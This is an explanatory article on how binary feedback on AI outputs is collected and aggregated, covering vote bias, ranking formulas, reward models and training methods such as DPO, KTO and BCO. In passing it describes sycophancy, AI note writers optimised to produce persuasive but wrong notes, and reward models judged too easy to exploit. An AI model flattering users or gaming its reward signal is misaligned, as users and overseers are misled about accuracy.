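# Biases from aggregating noisy binary feedback on AI outputs

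## What does a helpful or unhelpful vote on an AI output record?

In binary feedback, a person reads an answer, note or draft written by an AI system and picks one of two values, such as helpful or unhelpful, thumbs up or thumbs down, or "A is better" or "B is better". Companies and platforms then combine many of these votes into a score for one piece of text, a ranking of competing AI models, or a signal for training the next model. Any rule for combining the votes is called an aggregation rule.

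These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to what users type. Nobody can write down in code what makes a reply good, so developers rely on human judgement. Another reason, according to Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

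A popular service can easily gather many votes, but a large number of votes removes only some kinds of error. The kind of error an operator faces depends on who voted, what options they had, what they had seen beforehand, and what they meant by their vote.

### Three places where people vote

In a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on a reply. The vote goes to the company, and other users never see it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on the entire conversation around a vote, even when the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for Claude's commercial products, in which Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity, and may use the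 conversation for research, for studying user behaviour and for training. Neither company commits to using any particular vote.

At least one use of this feedback is documented. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, recount that OpenAI took replies ChatGPT users had reported as non-factual, added more labelled comparisons, and trained reward models on both. A reward model learns from human judgements to score outputs, and its scores guide the training of another model. These reward models helped make GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5.

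In Community Notes, a public programme on the social network X, volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X launched the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and has accepted notes written by AI systems since July 2025. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on the platform for three months. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, their paper on the trial, reports that X labels such notes as AI-created and has people rate them in the same way as other notes.

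Raters choose Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which X codes as 1, 0.5 and 0. These options form a single scale from bad to good, though the vote is not strictly binary. Only contributors see a note until enough of them with differing viewpoints have approved it. The note then gains helpful status, and X shows it to everyone beneath the post. X publishes the algorithm and the data behind it, so outsiders can study individual ratings, although contributors' activity is no longer linked to their ordinary X profiles.

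A rating on Community Notes also affects the person who gives it. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, explain that a contributor's "rating impact" rises when their rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it does not. Newcomers must reach a score of 5 before they may write notes.

A model leaderboard ranks AI models against one another. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. The public sees the votes only as a combined ranking, and Arena shares some of the feedback with the companies that build the models. While it was called LMArena, the site also told voters that they might find the two answers tied or both below their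 standards. In a separate mode, visitors choose which models to compare and know the names throughout. Arena keeps those votes for research and leaves them out of the public ranking.

Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, an Arena vote is relative. Lambert notes that in all data of this kind, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, not correct in any absolute sense. A voter can therefore pick a winner between two wrong answers. Even when raters are asked for finer distinctions, much of the detail may be lost later. In an early Anthropic project that Lambert describes, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, and the developers then reduced it to a binary signal to train the reward model.

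### What a click can mean

A person may vote "helpful" because the output was correct, useful for what they set out to do, pleasant to read, or in agreement with what they already believed. All four are often true of the same output, which is why a single button works as well as it does.

Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant to check a business plan before she takes it to her bank. She is confident that the plan is sound, but the assistant correctly replies that the plan counts the same income twice and that the business would lose money in its first year. The reply is useful because she can still fix the plan, but it is unpleasant and contradicts her. If she presses thumbs-down, the company receives a negative vote on a correct and useful answer.

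Small changes to the reply can alter some of the four qualities without altering the others. If the assistant had praised her market research before naming the error, the reply would have been more pleasant but would still have contradicted her. If it had said only that the business would lose money, without saying where the error was, the reply would have been correct but not very useful. If it had called the plan excellent, the reply would have pleased her and agreed with her but been false, and it could easily have earned a thumbs-up.

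When a model regularly falls into this last pattern, it is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Lambert lists it among the subtle biases that can pass from preference data into a trained model, and mentions an open question about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. In a chat assistant and on Arena, the same person normally does both. Community Notes raters did not ask for the note, so they aren't hoping for an agreeable answer to their own question, but they can still want to see their own side vindicated. Mohammadi and colleagues review earlier work in which contributors tended to rate notes by political opponents as unhelpful.

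People also often discover only later whether an output was useful. The woman may change her mind on Monday, when she sees how the bank would have responded to the original plan. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that ChatGPT's users could not change their feedback after submitting it.

This isn't limited to casual users. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers on steering language models with human feedback and found that researchers often sought "high-quality" or "preferred" outputs without much discussion of whether people agree on what high quality is. They argue that a "good" output is objective only in the abstract. That seems about right for tone, tact or completeness, but too strong for questions of fact, such as whether a plan counts income twice.

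The gap between helpful and correct matters most where the vote decides what other people read. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), who include members of X's Community Notes team, warn that AI writers optimised for high ratings could become skilled at producing persuasive notes that are wrong. They did not measure whether this happens. Li and Bakker treat the ratings as the ground truth of user judgement, which is fair as long as they are not read as ground truth about the posts. The rating-impact score makes the ratings a slightly less clear record of that judgement, because it gives newcomers who want to write notes some reason to guess how others will rate.

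Designers can ask voters for reasons. Community Notes offers optional tags such as "Incorrect information" and "Argumentative or biased language", and ChatGPT's feedback window in 2023 had checkboxes modelled on the slogan "helpful, honest, and harmless". These record some of the reasons behind a vote, but only for voters who fill them in.

### Noise, bias and independence

Three symbols keep the quality of an output apart from people's reactions to it.

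- Y is the quality of the output: Y = 1 if it is good, Y = 0 if it is not.
- R is the decision to vote: R = 1 if a person who has seen the output votes on it, R = 0 if that person stays silent.
- F is the vote itself: F = 1 for helpful, F = 0 for unhelpful.

Somebody has to define "good" beforehand, for instance as "factually correct", because the same text can have different values of Y for correctness, usefulness, pleasantness and agreement. Under that definition, the business-plan reply is good but received an unhelpful vote (Y = 1, R = 1, F = 0). When R = 0, there is no vote and F has no value, which is different from a negative vote. For a choice between two answers, Y = 1 means that A is the better answer, and F = 1 means that the voter chose A. The middle rating on Community Notes counts as F = 0.5.

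An operator who wants to know how often an assistant's replies are good is after P(Y = 1), the probability that a reply is good. What the operator has is the share of helpful votes among the votes cast. The distance between the two splits into two parts:

observed share − P(Y = 1) = [observed share − P(F = 1 | R = 1)] + [P(F = 1 | R = 1) − P(Y = 1)]

Here P(F = 1 | R = 1) is the share of helpful votes the operator would see after collecting an unlimited number of votes in the same way. Noise is the random difference between the observed share and this long-run share, and it shrinks as independent votes accumulate. Bias is the difference between the long-run share and the truth, and it stays the same size however many votes come in.

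An invented example shows how bias and noise differ. Suppose 60% of an assistant's replies are correct, and voters approve 90% of the correct replies and 30% of the wrong ones, because some wrong replies are appealing. The long-run share of helpful votes is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, so the bias is 6 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the noise, is √(0.66 × 0.34 / n) for n independent votes. It is 4.7 points with 100 votes, 1.5 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. With 100 votes, the operator can hardly tell the bias from noise. More votes reduce the noise but not the bias, so 10,000 votes give a precise estimate of the 66% approval rate rather than the 60% of replies that are correct.

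Mistaken votes bias the overall share of helpful votes only when mistakes in one direction outnumber those in the other. If 60% of replies were correct, and voters rejected 10% of the correct replies and approved 15% of the wrong ones, each kind of mistake would affect 6 replies in every 100, and the long-run share of helpful votes would still be 60%.

The noise calculation assumed that votes are independent. Two votes on the same output are independent if, once you know the output's quality, learning one vote doesn't help you predict the other. In symbols, P(F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 1 | Y) = P(F₁ = 1 | Y) × P(F₂ = 1 | Y). If ten people judge the reply about the business plan, each with a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten instead rely on the same accounting guide, which has a 30% chance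 of being wrong on this point, the chance that all ten reject the reply is 30%.

Keeping votes private, as chat assistants do, stops people from copying one another, but it doesn't remove the influence of a shared accounting guide. Arena withholds model names until after the vote, which keeps the reputation of a model's maker from influencing voters, but two voters may still both be swayed too easily by confident prose.

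### Who presses the buttons

R deserves as much attention as F because the votes can provide information only about the people who cast them. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed ChatGPT users in May 2023 to find out who gave feedback, how and why. After pilots with 32 respondents at their university, they advertised the survey on their social media accounts, on forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts, and on a ChatGPT Discord server. They also recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. There, they used a short screening survey about chatbot use and feedback. They kept 526 responses.

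Of these respondents, 76.0% had used the thumbs buttons. ChatGPT also let users ask for a second version of a reply and say whether it was better, worse or the same, and 62.9% had done that. Only 29.0% had added a written comment. Among the 400 who had used the thumbs, 53.3% reported doing so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT.

The researchers were looking for people who had given feedback, and they state that the sample represents no wider population, so the 76% can't be read as the share of ordinary users who vote. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35, and 41.0% had used AI, machine-learning or data-science tools beyond casual exploration before they tried ChatGPT. The 76% also can't be read as the share of replies that receive a vote, because respondents were reporting on their own occasions of use, and one occasion may contain many replies.

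The reasons for silence are more informative, small as the group is. Seventy-eight people who had used none of the three kinds of feedback explained why:

| Reason for not giving feedback | People |
|---|---|
| Unaware of the option | 27 |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 |
| Satisfied, and felt no need | 17 |
| Unsure how to do it | 7 |
| Other | 5 |
| Dissatisfied, but doubted that feedback would help | 1 |

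The 27 who did not know about the buttons stayed silent for a reason with no evident connection to the quality of the replies, but the 17 satisfied users stayed silent because they were content. If that second pattern held more widely, the votes cast would understate satisfaction. Seventy-eight people from an unrepresentative sample cannot establish that it does, but they are enough to show that R may depend on what F would have been.

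Frequent users, especially daily users, were also more likely to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were statistically significant but weak.

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the design of the buttons affects both who gives feedback and what they report. Users had to hold a conversation with ChatGPT before they could comment on it, and they voted without being able to discuss the reply with other users. Respondents who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the tool or report a fault. In a tally that gave each person's main motive extra weight, contributing to development scored 159 and raising social or ethical concerns scored 32. Yet when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it had specifically asked for feedback on harmful outputs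 and new risks.

The researchers attribute this tilt to the interface. They may be right, but they had no second interface to compare it with, and people who use a tool for essays and emails may care more about whether it works. The change in the feedback channels is easier to document. In late 2022, OpenAI ran a contest that invited free-form reports of risks and harms through an online form. By May 2023, users usually gave feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with an optional text box. By May 2024, pressing thumbs-down brought up preset categories instead of the text box.

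## How are votes turned into a ranking or a training signal?

The simplest way to rank outputs is to count the helpful votes for each one. The count is fair only if the same number of people have seen each output. An answer approved by 850 of the 100,000 people who saw it will beat one approved by 9 of the 10 who saw it.

Ranking items by helpful votes minus unhelpful votes takes criticism into account but still favors items that more people have seen and rated. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, compares an item with 600 positive and 400 negative ratings to one with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings. The first item has a higher share of positive ratings (60% against 55%), but it ranks lower because its score is 200 and the second item's is 1,000.

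Ranking by the share of helpful votes solves that problem, but it gives a share based on two votes as much weight as one based on thousands. In Miller's example, an item with 2 positive ratings and no negative ones outranks an item with 100 positive ratings and 1 negative.

Miller recommends a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It takes the share of helpful votes p̂ and the number of votes n, and gives the lowest long-run share that is still reasonably compatible with those votes:

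lower bound = [p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The constant z sets how cautious the bound is. With z = 1.96, the result is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The chance that the real share is at least that high is closer to 97.5% than to the 95% Miller gives, because in half of the cases where the interval misses the real share, the share lies above it.

Suppose one answer has 9 helpful votes out of 10 and another has 850 out of 1,000:

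| Rule | 9 of 10 | 850 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful votes | 9 | 850 |
| Helpful minus unhelpful | 8 | 700 |
| Share of helpful votes | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Wilson lower bound | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Ranking by share puts the first answer ahead, but ranking by the Wilson bound reverses the order, because an answer with a 90% share from only ten votes could have a long-run share far below 90%. As the number of votes n grows, the terms containing z shrink towards zero and the bound approaches the plain share.

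This caution puts new outputs at a disadvantage. The formula gives zero to an output that all 1,000 voters rejected, and Miller's code also gives zero to an output with no votes. If the ranking decides what people see, a good new answer may take a long time to get the votes it needs.

The Wilson bound also deals only with noise. It assumes independent votes, each with the same chance of being helpful, and it estimates the long-run share of helpful votes, not the share of good outputs. In the earlier example of an assistant with 60% correct replies and 66% approval, 6,600 helpful votes out of 10,000 give a lower bound of 65%, which is above the true 60%.

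### Choices between two answers

Where people choose between two answers, as on Arena, the share of wins depends on the opponents. A mediocre model that meets only weak ones may win 80% of its votes. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, allows for this by giving each competitor a score r:

P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring side a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

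A program fits the scores by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. It can start with equal scores and go through the votes one by one. For each vote, it calculates the result's probability under the current scores, then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to one minus that probability, so an upset changes the scores much more than an expected win does. The program repeats this in small steps until the adjustments cancel out. The resulting scores minimise the sum of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all votes.

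Fitted scores can rank models that voters never compared directly. If A beats B in 70% of votes and B beats C in 70%, each gap in score is log(70/30), or 0.85, and adding the two gaps gives a prediction that A would beat C in about 84% of votes.

The prediction depends on one number per competitor being enough. Suppose voters in fact prefer C to A 70% of the time, perhaps because different strengths stand out in different pairings. If each pairing gets the same number of votes, the best fit gives all three competitors the same score and wrongly predicts 50% for every pair. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) treats such a cycle as the standard case in which Bradley–Terry fails to capture people's preferences.

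Bradley–Terry scores, like the votes behind them, are also only relative, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. If one model has won every vote, no finite score fits best, because a higher score always makes those votes more probable. Programs usually handle this by penalizing extreme scores.

A reward model extends the idea from competitors to individual replies. It computes a score r(x, y) for any prompt x and reply y, including replies nobody has voted on. Developers usually train it by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the reply the voter chose and y_l is the reply the voter passed over (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*). This method assumes that a single scale of quality underlies everyone's choices. Models of individual voters drop that assumption.

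### Predicting the vote

A thumbs-up rates one reply, so there is no losing reply whose score can be subtracted. Developers can instead train a classifier to predict the vote and use its prediction as the reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with "Love" reactions, hearts that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them tended to return. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

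The procedure had four steps.

1. Label every reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not.
2. Build a training set of one million examples in which 10% have hearts. In ordinary traffic only about 0.1% do, so a classifier could be 99.9% accurate by never predicting one.
3. Take an existing language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and replace its output layer with one that produces a single probability p. The model reads up to ten turns of the conversation, the latest prompt and the reply.
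4. Adjust the model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a reply with a heart and −log(1 − p) for a reply without one. Confident mistakes cost the most: predicting a 90% chance of a heart costs 0.1 if the heart is there and 2.3 if it is not.

Adding extra hearts to the training set inflates the classifier's probabilities, so a prediction of 50% corresponds to about a 0.9% chance of a heart in ordinary traffic. The order of the replies stays the same, which is enough for choosing between them.

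Step 1 makes a bigger assumption by giving both silence and dislike the label 0. The classifier therefore estimates P(R = 1 and F = 1), the chance that a user votes and votes favourably, rather than P(F = 1 | R = 1), the chance that a vote is favourable. A reply can score low because people rarely react to replies like it. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a friendly conversation, so an accurate answer about tax law could easily score below a warm goodbye. The classifier also penalised justified refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped.

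Han and colleagues averaged the classifier's scores on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot, then compared the averages with the rate of hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, which is good evidence that the classifier can forecast hearts but does not show that hearts track quality. Han and colleagues also warn that the classifier would give too much weight to positive tone if used alone.

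They therefore combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, both trained on experts' choices between pairs of replies. For each training prompt, the chatbot wrote several replies, a reward model picked the best, and training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like it. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts 0.1 or 0.3. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) is more cautious. It uses vote-predicting models only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies, because its developers judged them too easy to exploit in direct training.

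### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can also train the language model directly on votes. For pairs of replies, the usual method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training began. A reply's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the model divided by its probability under the copy, so a reply that has become twice as likely has a reward of log 2, or 0.69, and one that has become half as likely has a reward of −0.69. DPO multiplies these rewards by a constant β, puts them into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the scores, and trains the model to increase the resulting probability that the chosen reply wins.

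Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues designed, needs only single replies with a label of good or bad. They took the idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. With r for the reward of a reply and z₀ for the reference point, the value of each training example is:

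- v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the vote was helpful
- v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the vote was unhelpful

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for helpful votes and λ_U for unhelpful ones. Training lowers the loss by pushing the rewards of approved replies above the reference point and those of rejected replies below it. The constant β, usually 0.1, controls how quickly v levels off.

In theory, the reference point z₀ is the average reward of all the replies the model would now write. Subtracting it from a reply's reward, r, keeps the model from scoring well through a change that affects all its replies equally. If the model becomes cheerful in every reply, the reward of its approved replies may rise by 2, but if its average reward also rises by 2, r − z₀ is unchanged. To increase r − z₀ for approved replies, the model has to learn what distinguishes them.

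Computing that average exactly would be slow, because the model would have to write many new replies. KTO instead estimates it from a small batch of examples. It pairs each prompt with a reply to a different prompt, averages the rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but it seems useful. Without a reference point, their model scored 3.6 points lower on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and 4.0 points lower on school mathematics.

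The class weights λ_D and λ_U set how much helpful and unhelpful votes count, respectively. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ_D times the number of helpful votes is 1 to 1.5 times λ_U times the number of unhelpful votes. With 900 helpful votes, 100 unhelpful ones, and λ_D = 1, λ_U should be between 6 and 9. They also used this rule in tests with almost no helpful votes. The range gives helpful votes slightly more total weight than unhelpful ones, the reverse of the loss aversion that inspired the method. For tasks such as preventing toxic replies, they suggest giving unhelpful votes more weight instead.

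This weighting assumes that the ratio of helpful to unhelpful votes contains no useful information. It also amplifies any peculiarities of the people who cast the rarer vote. If the 100 unhelpful votes come mostly from programmers, each programmer's vote counts six to nine times as much as a satisfied user's.

KTO's value function levels off at both ends, so examples with extreme rewards hardly affect the model. If voters approved a reply that the model has learned to give a very low probability, their vote has little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this helps because some such votes are errors, but they concede that it may also exclude difficult examples the model needs. When they replaced the function with one that doesn't level off for surprising votes, scores on the same two tests fell by 9.4 and 11.0 points. Discounting surprising votes can protect against scattered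 mistakes, but it protects much less against a mistake that most voters share, because the model can learn that mistake early, and the votes are then no longer surprising.

DPO and KTO also treat disagreement among voters differently. Suppose 51% of voters prefer answer A to answer B. With β = 0.1, a fully trained DPO model will still write B more often if the original model was more than about 1.5 times as likely to write B as A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with equal class weights, a KTO update moves the model towards the majority's choice. The difference matters mainly when voters are almost evenly split. If 60% preferred A, the original model would have to favour B by a factor of about 58 for the DPO model to still write B more often.

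In experiments on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. Most of the data came from pairs, which Ethayarajh and colleagues split by labelling every chosen reply good and every rejected reply bad. They call this assumption naive, and it is, because a reply that narrowly lost may still be excellent. In one check, they kept only one reply per prompt, which removed the pairs and 72% of the data. KTO's replies then beat the reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO with the full data. The margins of error were nearly 4 points each way, so the safest conclusion is that single labels did about as well as pairs. None of these experiments tested feedback from people who decided for themselves when to vote.

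Developers have begun to apply KTO to weaker signals of that kind. *ToolRec* (2026) trains a phone-style, on-device assistant to suggest queries, and treats each click as approval and each non-click as rejection. It calculates two weights for every example, one from user behaviour and one from the system's own measure of usefulness. It uses the larger weight for a click and the smaller for a non-click, so an ignored suggestion counts heavily against the model only when both weights are large.

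### Training the model as a classifier

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler method, BCO. It uses the same reward as DPO, including the constant β, but treats σ(r) as the predicted probability of a thumbs-up. It then applies the cross-entropy loss from the vote-predicting classifier, so the model being trained also serves as the vote predictor.

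The claimed link to pairwise training is an inequality. For a good reply with reward r_w and a bad reply with reward r_l:

−log σ(r_w − r_l) < −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)

The left side is the DPO loss, which needs both replies. The right side has a separate term for each reply, so the two terms can come from separate votes. The inequality holds because the right side equals log[(1 + e^(−r_w))(1 + e^(r_l))], and multiplying out the brackets gives the expression inside the DPO loss's logarithm plus two positive terms. If training brings the right side close to zero, the DPO loss must be close to zero too.

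The gap between the DPO loss and its upper bound, the classifier loss, can be large. With rewards of 1 for the good reply and −1 for the bad one, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classifier loss is 0.63. With rewards of 5 and 3, the DPO loss is still 0.13, because it depends only on the difference between the rewards, but the classifier loss rises to 3.06 because the bad reply has a high reward. Jung and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a shift δ from every reward, where δ is halfway between the average rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down replies. A shift of 4 turns 5 and 3 into 1 and −1 and brings the classifier loss back to 0.63. Their claim that BCO "implicitly" minimises the DPO loss is still somewhat generous, because lowering an upper bound limits how high the DPO loss can be but doesn't guarantee that the two methods produce the same model.

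Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* that the shift δ drifts towards the rewards of whichever kind of example dominates a batch, so they keep a separate running average for each kind. Jung and colleagues' formula already gives both averages equal weight, so any drift must come from how programs compute δ on small batches.

A more serious problem is that the inequality compares a good and a bad reply to the same prompt, but real votes rarely come in such pairs. If an assistant writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up votes will be on writing replies and most thumbs-down votes on coding replies. The model may then learn to make its coding replies less likely, regardless of their quality.

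BCO tries to correct this by weighting each thumbs-down by how common its prompt is among thumbs-up votes divided by how common it is among thumbs-down votes. Suppose 1,000 thumbs-up votes include 900 on writing and 100 on coding, while 1,000 thumbs-down votes include 200 on writing and 800 on coding. A thumbs-down on writing gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a thumbs-down on coding gets 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The weighted thumbs-down votes then split 900 to 100, like the thumbs-up votes. Real prompts don't fall into two neat categories, so a small classifier estimates the ratio from the text of each prompt.

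This correction assumes that the two sets of votes differ only in their mix of prompts. Suppose beginners and experts ask for the same piece of code. The beginners approve because it looks tidy, and the experts disapprove because it fails on large files. The prompts are identical, so the weights do not account for the fact that different people cast the two kinds of vote. The direction of the correction is also questionable, because it matches the complaints to the prompts that already earn approval. In the earlier example, each complaint about coding, where the assistant most needs to improve, counts for only an eighth of a vote. Jung and colleagues tried reweighting the thumbs-up votes instead, which gave the best result on one dataset but did worse than no reweighting on another.

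Experiments by Jung and colleagues give the prompt correction limited support. In one, they took most good replies from one type of task and most bad replies from another, with both kinds of reply available for only a quarter of the data. On the task that supplied most of the bad replies, KTO and uncorrected BCO did worse than the starting model, while corrected BCO improved on it. In another, a model with 1.6 billion parameters won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 after plain classifier training, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the prompt weights and 16.2% with both. The votes in this second experiment were simulated by counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, so the weights corrected for differences between tasks but were not tested on votes from self-selected users.

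### Reading a verdict in a written reply

Most users don't vote, but many send another message, and one like "that's wrong, try again" shows what they thought of the answer. Developers can have a language model label these messages as satisfied or unsatisfied and then use the labels like votes. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives labeling rules for programmers' chats with a coding assistant. The rules count "thanks!" as satisfied and a complaint about outdated code as unsatisfied. If the user only pastes in a new error message, the label is "cannot judge".

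The user's next message contains information about their satisfaction that the assistant's reply lacks. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier that saw only the conversation and the reply detected satisfaction with a balanced accuracy of about 75%. Adding the user's next message raised it to about 95%. On data from a deployed chatbot, whose users did not have to explain what was wrong, a related measure of accuracy rose only from 65 to 71 out of 100.

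High overall accuracy can also hide many errors. In *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91.7% of the time on whether a message expressed satisfaction. But according to the annotators, about 27% of the messages it labelled satisfied were not, and it missed about 27% of those that were (precision and recall were both around 73%). These figures imply that only about 15% of the messages expressed satisfaction, so a program that labelled every message as not satisfied would have been right about 85% of the time. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which uses a smaller OpenAI model to find feedback in real chats, in its title calls such feedback a noisy learning signal.

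Polite complaints and sarcasm cause errors that lean toward approval. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), the language model Qwen3-32B wrote 6,506 reactions of known kinds and then labeled them. It never mistook a firm rejection for approval, but it labeled as approval about half of the polite complaints, half of the sarcastic remarks, a quarter of the reactions in which a user settled for a poor result, and 16% of the warm thanks for a failed attempt.

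Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 of the other 400 complain politely. If the labelling model classifies 100 of those polite complaints as approval, apparent satisfaction rises from 60% to 70%, even if it labels everyone else correctly.

Kongsilp reduced the problem by having a smaller model first check whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On 2,622 reactions from simulated shoppers, the share of give-ups and polite complaints misclassified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of plain acceptances recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%. The 1.0% figure is probably too low, because Kongsilp built the new version after seeing the old one fail with the same simulated shoppers, and its instructions included an example almost identical to one of those failures.

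Even a perfect reader is limited by what the user knows. In a simulated customer-service test, the customers could not see the database that showed whether the assistant had done what they asked. Before any training, the improved reader found 34 approvals in 292 conversations, 20 of them after the assistant had failed. It classified those 20 correctly, since the customers were sincerely thanking the assistant for work it had not done.

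## What is lost when the options offered to voters are one-sided?

People can only express judgements that the interface offers an option for. Some products have a like button but no way to register dislike. Others ask people to compare answers that all have the same fault, or to pick a winner when neither answer deserves to win. Collecting more votes does not recover the missing judgements, because new voters have the same limited options.

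### A single button

Suppose an operator shows answer A to 1,000 people and answer B to another 1,000. With both an upvote and a downvote button, they would respond like this:

| Answer | Upvotes | Downvotes | Silent | Upvotes minus downvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 880 | +80 |
| B | 150 | 300 | 550 | −150 |

A wins easily when voters have both buttons. But if the operator removes the downvote button, and the people who would have pressed it do nothing instead, B wins by 150 upvotes to 100.

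Without a downvote button, 850 people don't vote on answer B, including 300 who disliked it. The others may have had no opinion, liked the answer without voting, or never read it, but all 850 look the same in the log.

B has 50 more upvotes but 280 more downvotes, so counting only upvotes puts the two answers in the wrong order. If both had received the same number of downvotes, the upvote count and the net score would have given the same order. A like button is therefore most misleading when some outputs divide readers and others do not.

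A report button on its own has a different weakness. Ranking answers by fewest reports would correctly put A ahead of B, but a dull answer that 5 people liked and 5 disliked would rank first, even though its net score is 0 and A's is +80.

The downvote button also narrows the possible range for the share of all viewers who liked A or B. With upvotes alone, the share who liked B could be anywhere from 15%, if every satisfied viewer pressed the button, to 100%, if every silent viewer also liked it. The 300 downvotes lower the upper limit to 70%. For A, the range only shrinks from 10–100% to 10–98%. The ranges still overlap, so the scores of +80 and −150 describe only the people who voted.

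Records of what people actually read would help with part of the problem. If all 1,000 people read B but only 500 read A, then 20% of A's readers upvoted it, compared with 15% of B's. An operator who counts every display as a reading would miss A's higher upvote rate among its readers.

### Learning from copies and other one-way signals

Copying a reply works like pressing a lone like button. A user who copies an answer into a document probably found it useful, but there is no opposite action for a useless answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a way to train a reward model on such signals. They treat a copy as the product of two hidden facts, each equal to 1 or 0:

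copy = liked × acted

"Acted" means that the user was disposed to give feedback on this reply. Only one of the four combinations leaves a trace:

| Did the user like the reply? | Was the user disposed to act? | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Copy |
| No | Yes | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Nothing |
| No | No | Nothing |

The log therefore has no definite negatives. Machine-learning researchers call this positive-unlabelled data, and standard methods for it usually assume that every silent case has the same chance of being a hidden positive. Wang and colleagues point out that this assumption is unrealistic for chat assistants, because people often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good conversational reply. Suppose 60% of users like a factual answer and 50% of those copy it, while 90% like a conversational reply and 5% of those copy it. The copy rates are 30% and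 4.5%, so the less popular response looks almost seven times as good.

Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates liking and acting separately.

1. A frozen language model converts each prompt and reply into a list of numbers.
2. Two small networks read those numbers. One estimates q, the chance that the user liked the reply, and the other estimates t, the chance that the user was disposed to act.
3. For each reply without a copy, the program calculates the chance that the user liked it anyway, which is q(1 − t) / (1 − qt). A copied reply counts as liked for certain.
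4. The program uses these chances as partial labels to adjust the first network, adjusts the second in the same way, and repeats the process.

Suppose the first network assigns q = 0.8 to two replies, a factual answer with t = 0.9 and small talk with t = 0.1. If the user copies neither reply, the chance that they liked it is 29% for the factual answer and 78% for the small talk. A missing reaction is strong evidence against a reply only if users normally react to that kind of reply.

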